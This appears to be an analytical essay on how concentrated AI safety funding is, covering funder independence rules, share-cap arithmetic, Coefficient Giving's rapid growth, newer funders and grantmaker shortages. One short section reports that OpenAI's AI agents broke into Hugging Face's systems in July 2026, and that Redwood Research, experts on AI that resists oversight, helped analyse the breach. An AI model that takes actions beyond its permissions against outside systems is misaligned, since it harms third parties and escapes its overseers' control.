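METR has tightened its donation rules. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives, and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. It now says it can't accept any donation made by, or at the direction of, an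 employee of a leading AI company.

The stricter rule makes METR more financially independent but also makes it harder to find new donors, because employees of AI companies are among the most likely new supporters of AI safety. An evaluator that turns them away has to rely more on longstanding donors, some of whom invest in the same companies. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess. This standard covers only the evaluator's own investments, so METR can meet it while taking money from Tallinn.

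Other groups have made different choices about funding. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Charging companies makes Apollo less reliant on philanthropy, but it has to worry about losing customers. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it refuses separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also receives funding from companies such as Google. The Tarbell Center accepts no money from companies that build frontier AI and no personal gifts from their employees.

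Policy groups rely more on disclosure and editorial control. According to the Longterm Wiki, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy now discloses its funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and friendly governments, and says it controls what it publishes. This information would have answered some of the questions people had about the institute in 2023.

Personal ties are harder to manage. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at Anthropic. He was also an unpaid adviser to METR, which disclosed the marriage on its page about him, *Holden Karnofsky*, so readers could decide how much it mattered. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says in general terms that many staff have close ties to groups that benefit from its grants. Coefficient Giving published more about particular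 relationships before August 2017. An internal policy can still keep someone with a conflict of interest from approving a grant, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Long grants with few restrictions protect editorial freedom best. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year and gets 60% of it from one donor. If it offends the donor three months before a one-year grant ends, it has three months to find another $1.2 million a year, compared with three years if it is two years into a five-year grant. The group may become less willing to risk offending the donor as the renewal date approaches, so donors can help by deciding on renewals early. The grant should also be for general support, because project funding gives the donor more control over what the group studies.

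| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing money from AI companies and their staff | Financial separation | Donors who own AI shares, and free access to models |
| Charging companies a market price | Editorial freedom from donors | The wish to keep a customer |
| Recusing staff with a financial interest | Financial separation | Friendships, unless the rule covers them |
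| Publishing the names of funders | Credibility | Money that arrived through another group |
| Keeping control of what is published | Editorial freedom | The donor's choice not to renew |
| Long, unrestricted grants | Editorial freedom | The approach of the renewal date |

Limits on how much one donor provides also protect editorial freedom, though the group has to find the other donors first.

None of these rules guarantees credibility with opponents. METR had refused company money for years when critics said it was effectively working for Anthropic. In policy work, who the donor is can matter as much as the rules. Coefficient Giving has argued that conservative groups benefit from having recognisably conservative funders, and groups working on European policy from having European ones. That makes sense even if the research would be the same whoever funded it, because officials often decide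 whether to listen before they have read it.

Anthropic has also started working with other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a large commercial company that nobody is likely to mistake for an effective altruist group. It may want to sell Anthropic other services, so its independence is also imperfect, but for different reasons than METR's. A finding that both Accenture and METR reached would be harder to dismiss as the product of one donor's influence.

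### Redwood and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research was one of the two main outside organisations OpenAI brought in to analyse what had happened. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and had given it $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

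Redwood's main donors owned part of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which could have benefited from a damaging report. OpenAI was therefore taking a serious risk if funders' investments strongly influence their grantees. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but OpenAI's choice is better evidence than his denial because OpenAI had much more to lose if he was wrong.

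OpenAI may have had few alternatives, however, because not many groups share Redwood's expertise in AI systems that resist oversight. Berger said this kind of organisation wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that governments had struggled to keep qualified staff. OpenAI also chose the investigators itself. The choice would be stronger evidence of public trust in Redwood if Hugging Face, the victim, had made it.

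## 2025: The main funder looks for other donors

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was looking for other donors to AI safety, whom groups need if they are to limit any one donor's share of their budgets. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten during the year. In October it published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an appeal to anyone who could give at least $250,000 a year. It was already advising more than 20 individual donors to the field. Together they may not have given much, since twenty donors giving the minimum would provide only $5 million a year.

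### Four reasons to join

The appeal began with good projects that Good Ventures wouldn't fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. A donor without Good Ventures' restrictions could pick the best of these. But Good Ventures had just relaxed some of its restrictions, so a new donor who specialised in projects it wouldn't fund would have to keep checking for changes.

The second reason was that policy groups need donors who suit their politics or country. Because of this, Open Philanthropy usually advised AI donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money in a central fund. However, a conservative donor who follows its recommendations adds a suitable name but little independent judgement, and an opponent who learns about the advice may treat the gift as Open Philanthropy's own.

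Open Philanthropy also wanted other funders to correct its blind spots, as AISTOF had partly done in technical safety research. AISTOF could do this because it chose its own grants. A donor who works from Open Philanthropy's list will probably repeat most of its mistakes, so these blind spots are mainly a reason to have more evaluators. Open Philanthropy offered to introduce donors to AISTOF and to Longview Philanthropy, another donor adviser, and said it welcomed independent advice in the field.

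Finally, it thought the whole field had too little money and not much time. It cited a survey in which experts and forecasters estimated that an AI system able to match top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. AI models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey.

To show how small the field was, Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy, which received about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, but the 2024 totals that Coefficient Giving and Tallinn later reported add up to only about $220 million. Open Philanthropy must have counted many other donors or used a broader definition. The comparison is also weak evidence of underfunding, because one cause may have far more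 projects ready to use the money than the other.

### Are outside gifts two to five times as good?

Open Philanthropy said it could typically point outside donors to grants that were "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding is the next money Good Ventures would give after funding the projects it likes best, so the gap with its average grant would be smaller.

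The appeal doesn't include a calculation, and there may not have been a formal one. When it announced its new name a month later, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is less useful for goals such as preventing a global catastrophe. For such goals, its staff rely more on qualitative comparisons and on ranking projects. The range probably summarizes many such judgements.

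The people making the judgements also wanted more donors. Their advice was free, but outside money would help groups they already favoured and make their own organisation less dependent on one couple. They also estimated both values being compared, that of the grants they recommended and that of Good Ventures' marginal grants.

Even so, outside donors plausibly had some advantage. If a funder rules out projects for reasons other than quality, the best of those projects will probably be better than the weakest ones it funds. The size of the advantage is much less certain. It should shrink as new donors arrive and fund the best neglected projects. It also seems to leave out the harm that controversy could do to the donor, which was one reason Good Ventures had avoided some of these grants.

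A cautious donor could check the claim by asking an outside expert to rate a mix of recommended grants and recent marginal ones, without telling the expert which are which.

### How a share cap creates a match

Some of the claimed advantage comes from share caps, which are limits that a grantee or donor sets on how much of the grantee's budget may come from one source. For example, GiveWell (2017) describes a 20% cap on the share of its operating expenses that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving may cover.

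Suppose the main funder gives *F*, everyone else gives *O*, and the main funder may provide at most a fraction *s* of the total. Then

*F* ≤ *s* × (*F* + *O*)

which means that

*F* ≤ *O* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

So each extra outside dollar lets the main funder give another *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars.

| Cap on the main funder's share | Extra it may give per outside dollar | Most the group can gain |
|---|---|---|
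| 20% | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| 40% | $0.67 | $1.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $5.00 |

A stricter cap protects a group's independence better, but each outside dollar then brings in less of the main funder's money.

Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted to get less than half of their funding from any single source, so Open Philanthropy estimated that each dollar from another donor could allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. It had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

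The match is real only if the main funder would give more without the cap. Suppose a group has plans that cost $5 million and $2 million from other donors, and Good Ventures can provide at most half of its funding. Good Ventures would pay the remaining $3 million, but the cap limits it to $2 million. If a new donor gives $500,000, Good Ventures can add the same amount, and the group can carry out its plans.

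If the plans instead cost only $3 million, Good Ventures pays the remaining $1 million, a third of the budget and well below the cap. If the new donor then gives $500,000, Good Ventures can cut its own grant to $500,000. The group depends less on Good Ventures, which is worth something, but it has no more money than before. In effect, the new donor has paid for whatever Good Ventures does with the $500,000 it saved.

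One formula covers both cases. Count the good done by Good Ventures' marginal dollar as 1. Let *v* be the good done by a dollar at the group, and let *m* be the change in Good Ventures' grant to the group for each outside dollar. The outside dollar then does this much good:

*v* + *m* × (*v* − 1)

The second part is there because any money Good Ventures adds to this group has to come from its marginal grants elsewhere, and any money it saves goes back to them. For a group whose dollars do twice as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, the results are:

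| What Good Ventures does | *m* | Good done by the outside dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a dollar | 1 | 3 |
| Doesn't change its grant | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a dollar less | −1 | 1 |

If the group is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grants, the answer is always 1, so a match adds nothing by itself. With a one-to-one match, the group's work must be 1.5 times as good as those grants to reach the bottom of Open Philanthropy's range and three times as good to reach the top. Karnofsky had also thought that an outside dollar usually led Open Philanthropy to add less than a dollar, which would make the advantage smaller.

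The formula assumes that Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the matching money straight away. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI staff wrote that some money was going unspent for a year because they had too few people to investigate grants. A match that uses idle money takes less away from other groups, so it is worth more than the formula's estimate.

Researchers have looked for similar effects between governments and private donors. Lu's *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found almost no correlation between government grants and private donations. The average could be near zero because one replaced the other in many cases and attracted it in many others. Private donors also rarely study a charity's budget before giving. A large funder that reviews each grantee's finances is much more likely to adjust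 its grant in response to other donations, so a new donor has reason to ask what that funder would do without the new donation.

### When other money runs out

Share caps can't work for a whole field unless other donors give enough. Suppose the main funder has $80 million to give and all the other donors together have $20 million. If every group caps the main funder's share of its income at half, the main funder can give only $20 million, and the field's income falls from $100 million to $40 million.

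Something like this was already affecting some groups by 2026. Someone who had sometimes chosen grants for SFF asked why several well-known safety groups could still use another $10 million each when Coefficient Giving had so much money. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, gave several possible reasons. One was that a group might be trying to diversify its funders, and money from elsewhere was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. He didn't say which groups this applied to, but his answer supports the idea that caps sometimes kept Good Ventures from giving more, which is when an outside gift is most valuable.

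FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research and runs events for researchers, had more success finding several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that it secured this sum in 2025 and names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It said the mix of funders would help it stay independent and cope if one of them changed course.

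FAR.AI didn't publish how much each supporter gave. Its effective number of funders would be 5 if the five gave equal amounts and nobody else contributed, but about 1.5 if one gave 80% and the others 5% each.

Some of the five also share donors, so one donor's financial trouble could affect more than one of them. SFF distributes mainly Tallinn's money, and both he and Schmidt Sciences contribute to the AI Safety Fund. CSET began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, though the money it gave FAR.AI may have come from elsewhere. FAR.AI is probably still much safer than a group with one funder, because all five would have to turn it down before it lost all this support.

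### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organization acknowledged that it had spent most of its history working "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that many people thought of the two as the same thing. It planned to keep expanding its work with Good Ventures while adding other donors.

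The main practical change was that the funder's programmes became funds that other donors could join. It had already tried this outside AI. Twelve partners had committed more than $125 million to a fund for reducing lead poisoning. Another fund, for economic growth and scientific progress, had started with $120 million.

Donors who want to choose their own grants can ask for a custom list instead. Coefficient Giving also makes these lists for fields where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important. It already thought that AI policy groups need separate, identifiable donors, and custom lists meet that need better than a pooled fund does.

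There are probably plenty of potential donors. Coefficient Giving wrote that three quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5% of their wealth. When donors told Coefficient Giving why they didn't give more, one of the most common reasons was that they weren't confident they could find outstanding projects.

The main funder directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, when its total for all causes was just over $1 billion. Most of the outside money over those two years went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), so less than half can have gone to AI safety.

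Good Ventures' share of the total fell from about 85% to about 80%. Even if the remaining money had come from thousands of tiny donors, the effective number of donors would have risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6. Other donors' giving grew by a little over $100 million, but Good Ventures' grew by more than $200 million.

### More donors, the same advisers

The new donors did much less to diversify who chose the grants. In a pooled fund, Coefficient Giving's staff choose every grant. A donor with a custom list makes the final decision, but only among projects the staff have selected. Coefficient Giving also offers learning sessions for donors who want to understand a field, and some of these donors may eventually learn enough to disagree with Coefficient Giving.

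Sharing advisers has advantages. Anna McKelvey, a donor to the lead fund, told the Associated Press that she and her husband give mainly through groups of funders because "we don't have to compete for that talent." Experienced AI safety grantmakers are scarce, so twenty donors who each hired their own might well get worse advice.

But in Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger wrote that working with more donors would create a "somewhat appropriate temptation" to take fewer risks. He wanted to balance the benefits of working with others against the need to keep making bets that might seem weird. That could be difficult if each new donor has a few things they don't want to be associated with, as Good Ventures did.

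Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle superintelligent AI, was trying to raise $3.9 million. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) said that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated and endorsed the organization and were recommending it to their donors. If the campaign worked, Forethought could gain many new donors who had all relied on the opinion of one or both of these evaluators.

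Longview makes its own recommendations, though it isn't entirely separate from Coefficient Giving, which gave it early funding for its running costs. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

The change to separate funds also made concentration harder to measure. Each fund now has its own page of featured grants, replacing a single database for all of Coefficient Giving. The pages list only donors who agree to be named.

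### Do nonprofits do better with more sources of income?

The case for more funders assumes that a group with several sources of income is stronger than a group with one. Researchers have studied a similar question in other nonprofits for decades, and their results conflict.

Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater used records from almost 300,000 American nonprofits between 1991 and 2003. They found that income fluctuated less when it came more evenly from a variety of sources, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. But *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which covered 11,335 organisations from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification harmed their financial health.

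Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, wrote that about half of the studies favoured diversification and half concentration. The studies disagree partly because researchers define financial health differently. Some measure growth and others measure stability, reserves or survival, and a new source of income can improve one of these while harming another.

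In 2019, two teams, one of them Hung and Mark Hager, each published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Choi's 2025 dissertation, *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, summarises both as finding that diversification has little or no effect on financial vulnerability. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, Hager and Hung judged the arguments for and against to be about even. Extra income sources can give a nonprofit more freedom and help it survive the loss of one, but each takes staff time, and donors may give less if they think somebody else is already paying.

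Choi then used American data from 2004 to 2012 to study the period around the 2008 recession. Diversification made income steadier in normal times, but it helped less during the recession, when many sources fell together. AI safety groups faced a similar problem in 2022, when two of their largest donors' fortunes shrank at the same time.

The strongest case for concentration comes from very large nonprofits. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Perreault (2007) found 144 American organisations, excluding hospitals and colleges, that had been founded since 1970 and had reached at least $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, such as government money or corporate gifts, which supplied just over 90% of their income on average. Foundations were the main source for only two.

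Their consulting firm, Bridgespan, repeated the study in 2024 for Stanford Social Innovation Review, using 297 nonprofits founded since 1990. Again, more than 90% had a dominant type of income. Philanthropy, defined as gifts of at least $10,000 from foundations or individuals, was now the main type for 33 of them. That makes a large, donation-funded safety group look more feasible than it did in 2007.

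Both studies covered only organisations that had grown large. Many others may have relied on one type of income and closed when it disappeared, so the results don't show that concentration causes growth.

A type of income is different from a funder. A safety group funded equally by five foundations has an effective number of funders of 5. If researchers count all foundation grants as one type of income, its effective number of income types is 1, the same as for a group that gets all its money from Good Ventures. Most research on revenue diversification can't distinguish these two groups.

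The nonprofit leaders Foster and Perreault interviewed worried a lot about losing funding, and most relied on one type of income but not on a single payer. Population Services International, a global health nonprofit, once got more than 90% of its roughly $4 million in revenue from the US Agency for International Development. When its revenue had grown to more than $200 million, most of it still came from government agencies, but these now included German, British and Dutch ones and the United Nations.

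The equivalent for a safety group would be to get very good at raising money from foundations and then find more of them. It wouldn't have to start selling services or collecting small donations from the public, which could require new staff and distract it from its research. But Population Services International could approach many governments that already paid for health programmes, while a safety group in 2025 had far fewer large foundations to ask.

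## 2025 to 2026: How concentrated the money is now

AI safety groups looking for a second large funder had several more to approach by the end of 2026 than in early 2025. Coefficient Giving, already by far the largest funder, had also grown faster than ever.

### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up the groups that employ them). It committed $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

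The lower figures in its annual letter, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, cover technical safety only. If the definitions match, security and fieldbuilding received the other $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, and technical safety's share of the total grew from 27% to 45%.

In that March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start groups that could use more money later. Instead, giving was on course to almost triple. By September, Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants expected transformative AI sooner than before. The organisation also thought a wave of new donors might be coming, and wanted the field to be large enough to use their money well.

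Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Three stand out:

| Grantee | Amount | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | not stated | Alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | more than $70m | 2 years | Expanding its technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68m | 3 years | More data and benchmarks, and new work on the economics of AI |

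If all three count towards the 2026 total, they could make up as much as 30% of it.

Such growth can leave a grantee dependent on one funder, and Epoch AI is a good example. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving has supplied $47.8 million since 2022, or 96% of the donations with a stated amount, which gives Epoch an effective number of donors of about 1.1. Epoch also earns fees from companies and governments, so it is somewhat less dependent than this suggests. But Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant of $22.7 million was more than fifty times the size of SFF's that month.

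Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. It lists projects that Coefficient Giving would like to fund and offers funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The funder particularly hopes that staff at frontier AI companies will leave to start these initiatives. A group started in response may get both its idea and its whole first budget from Coefficient Giving.

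Coefficient Giving also invests in AI and biosecurity companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that it gives away the shares by default, to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest in the companies. The investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, and counts of grants may not include them.

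Outsiders can't easily check any of these totals. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's public grant lists showed about $287 million for 2026 by November, less than it said it had committed in August alone. The lists didn't include the grant to Resolution.

### The other funders

Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give at least $1 million a year, and it also runs private funds. On a web page it has since taken down, Longview said it aimed to direct $200 million in 2026, which would have made it the field's second-largest funder.

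The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. By August it had raised more than $60 million for 2026, and it planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, planned to give up to $100 million, compared with $30 million in 2025. It sometimes works with Astralis Foundation, whose *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer.

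Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, gave about $10 million to 27 academic safety projects in 2025. It held three more calls for proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November. The clearest new donor is Jan Beckers, a German technology investor. In September he committed €50 million over three to seven years through his Global Technology Risk Foundation, mostly for individuals and young organisations.

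Government schemes mainly suit researchers. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million, but some of that comes from Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, two government research agencies run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year.

AI companies often give computing power or other services instead of cash. The chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells training data, committed $5 million to cover researchers' time and the cost of using models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service, for safety research on models that anyone can download. Credits can save a research group a lot of money,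 but they can't cover salaries. The fund that the big AI companies set up through the Frontier Model Forum seems to be winding down.

Some expected money hasn't arrived. The Navigation Fund, which rescued several animal groups after 2024, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan no longer appears on its website. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants in 2025 totaling $7.1 million, about 1% of the value of Buterin's 2021 gift.

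Funders rarely publish their rejections, so it's hard to say exactly what work these funders support that Coefficient Giving wouldn't. AI welfare is the most likely example. Macroscopic funds it, and Longview has had a private fund for digital minds, although Good Ventures is now open to the subject too. Macroscopic also specialises in cooperation between AI systems, and Astralis in safety work in Asia, including China. These may be differences of emphasis rather than areas Coefficient Giving refuses to fund.

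None of these funders is an obvious source of money for public campaigns to slow AI down. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, and thought they needed money within weeks. Gates founded one such group and let the others describe themselves, so the post is partly an appeal for support. But the shortage is plausible, since several of the new funders don't take applications.

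### Recalculating the shares

The bulletin's November figures are the best available, though many are informed guesses. The 2026 column is for the whole year.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not stated | $100m |
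| SFF | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AISTOF | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m |
| Global Technology Risk Foundation | not stated | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m |
| LTFF and its successor | $1m | $4m |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** |
| **Largest share** | **72%** | **54%** |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.8** | **3.0** |

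The money was more concentrated in 2025 than in 2023, when the largest funder's share was 57% and the effective number of funders was 2.1. This comparison understates the increase, because the 2023 count included only three funders, which made funding that year look more concentrated than it was. Manifund's Trace database lists more than 800 funders of AI safety since 2007, but nearly all are too small to affect these numbers.

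The bulletin's July version gave 56% and an effective number of 2.7 for 2026. Most of the apparent improvement since then comes from adding Astralis and the Global Technology Risk Foundation, which the July table left out. Without them, November's effective number is also 2.7. Astralis was already making grants in 2025, but its entry for that year is blank, which makes the field look a little more concentrated than it was. If Astralis gave $20 million that year, the effective number for 2025 was 2.0.

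Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is also debatable. The bulletin adds up two of its funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead lowers its share to 69% and raises the effective number to 2.0.

The 2026 estimates for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview are the largest after Coefficient Giving's, but also the weakest. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of them. The $250 million estimate for the full year is a guess. Longview's figure relies on the goal it took down. In July the bulletin had instead used $350 million, which it got by doubling the $177 million rise in the total on Longview's website over six months. That rise may include older grants that Longview added late, and the second half of the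 year may not match the first.

| Change to the 2026 figures | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $130m | 58% | 2.8 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 62% | 2.4 |
| Longview moves $350m | 50% | 3.3 |
| Longview moves $75m | 58% | 2.7 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives nothing and Longview moves $75m | 68% | 2.1 |

In the worst of these cases, the field is about as concentrated as it was in 2023. So the claim that funding has become more diverse depends mostly on two organisations, one of which has not yet shown whom it funded. Macroscopic's $100 million, which covers animal welfare and other causes as well as AI, matters less because halving it only lowers the effective number to 2.9.

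Counting by donor makes the field look a bit more concentrated. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main 2026 round and paid for $29 million of the $63 million in recommended grants. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which had decided its grants by mid-November. Moving both amounts into Coefficient Giving's row gives a largest share of 56% and an effective number of 2.9. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety work and now makes small grants. Part of its amount should move too, because Coefficient Giving granted it $25.6 million in 2025 and later handed it a programme for people changing careers.

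### A smaller share and a bigger lead

Coefficient Giving's share fell in 2026 even though its giving grew 2.4-fold, because the other funders' total grew 5.4-fold, from $157 million to $852 million.

Coefficient Giving added $591 million from 2025 to 2026, far more than any other funder, so its lead over the second-largest funder grew from $349 million to $750 million. Its lead over all other funders combined, however, shrank from $252 million to $148 million.

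If Coefficient Giving had stopped its funding in 2025, other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep the field's income steady. In 2026, they would need to give 2.2 times as much. That is still a large increase, and they would have to provide $1 billion, compared with $409 million in 2025.

For the biggest grantees, Coefficient Giving's lead in dollars probably matters more than its share of funding. Epoch AI's new grant averages almost $23 million a year, which is about 2% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments but more than Schmidt Sciences was expected to spend on AI safety in total and nearly a quarter of Macroscopic's maximum. A group with a $1 million budget could replace Coefficient Giving's funding with a grant from any one of a dozen funders, but Epoch would have to persuade several of them to make it one of their largest grantees.

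### Is money still the scarce thing?

Many funders now say they have too few people to give away their money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If they split the bulletin's 2026 total evenly, each would give away $31 million to $62 million that year.

Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving has said that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, that would otherwise usually sit unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* repeats this estimate in recommending grantmaking as a career. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the author.

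The estimate is high compared with the average for existing staff. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams have 43 people, which works out at about $23 million each. A new hire would normally be expected to move less than the average, because colleagues have already picked the easiest large grants. The estimate may be higher because many of the 43 don't investigate grants, or because Muehlhauser was including money from other donors. Even if a new hire did move $30 million, someone else on the team might have made some of the same grants without them.

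Scott Alexander, an occasional SFF recommender, asked why well-known groups could still use another $10 million each, naming Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF hires people for a month or two, and they use common sense to move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

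Besides the groups that wanted money from someone else, Muehlhauser said three kinds of group could still be short of funds. Some could do useful things with more money, but nothing good enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some had found new uses for money since their last grant, and staff couldn't re-examine every grantee every few months. Others were waiting in the queue. He added that Alexander's information might be out of date, and another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five.

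Only the last two kinds of group need more grantmakers. Groups below the standard need a lower standard or someone else to evaluate them, and more hiring at Coefficient Giving won't help groups trying to diversify, because they need another donor.

Muehlhauser's better answer was that the new staff would spend most of their time on work SFF doesn't do, such as looking for gaps in the field, designing an organisation to fill one, and recruiting a founder. This takes far longer per grant than answering applications. SFF could therefore be good at the easy grants while Coefficient Giving hires for the hard ones, a possibility that Alexander's two options leave out.

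But it doesn't explain why the easy grants should wait. Five grants of $10 million would be 5% of Coefficient Giving's budget for the year, and a quick top-up for a group that staff already know shouldn't take months. Coefficient Giving says money is worth more to groups now than in two years, so waiting makes its grants less useful. It has since sped up its investigations and encouraged grantees to ask for more, so it seems to have accepted part of Alexander's point.

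A shortage of grantmakers isn't new, either. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, once said that staff capacity had held the team back too much, and that they had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Technical grants then more than tripled in 2025, helped by an open call and a simpler approval process, so the number of grantmakers evidently wasn't a fixed limit on spending.

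Funders can also get around limited staff time by making larger grants, because a $50 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $500,000 one. This favours groups that can absorb a lot of money at once, and small applicants increasingly have to go elsewhere. BlueDot, for example, had made 1,276 small grants by November, totalling $9.2 million, or about $7,000 each.

Hiring is not simple either. Coefficient Giving said in September that staff time was the main limit on its work and that it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have just filled its openings, or it may have lacked experienced managers for more junior staff, a problem Muehlhauser had mentioned. He named four colleagues to show that people could start soon after university, and a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

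One new source of staff is MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship whose participants help lead grant investigations. Coefficient Giving has funded MATS almost from the beginning. Recruits from MATS know the research well, but they will probably disagree with the funder less often than outsiders would.

### Two signatures

Coefficient Giving's two-person approvals save staff time, but they also change how many independent judgements a grant receives.

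Suppose each person independently approves a good but unusual project 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time.

| People who must agree | Good, unusual project approved | Bad project approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |

Everyone in the approval chain has a veto, so removing one person makes an unusual project considerably more likely to be approved. It also lets through five times as many bad projects. In practice the gap between the two rows is smaller, because the second and third people rely mostly on what the investigator has written.

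The change could bring more independent judgement to its grants as a whole. If one senior person used to approve every grant, that person's blind spots affected all of them. When different people approve different grants, each blind spot affects fewer of them, as long as the approvers don't all look for the same things.

Removing a signature takes away a veto, but an applicant to Coefficient Giving still gets only one chance. If the investigator isn't interested, nobody else there is likely to look at the project. In an SFF round, any one of a dozen recommenders can decide to fund it.

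## 2026: Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

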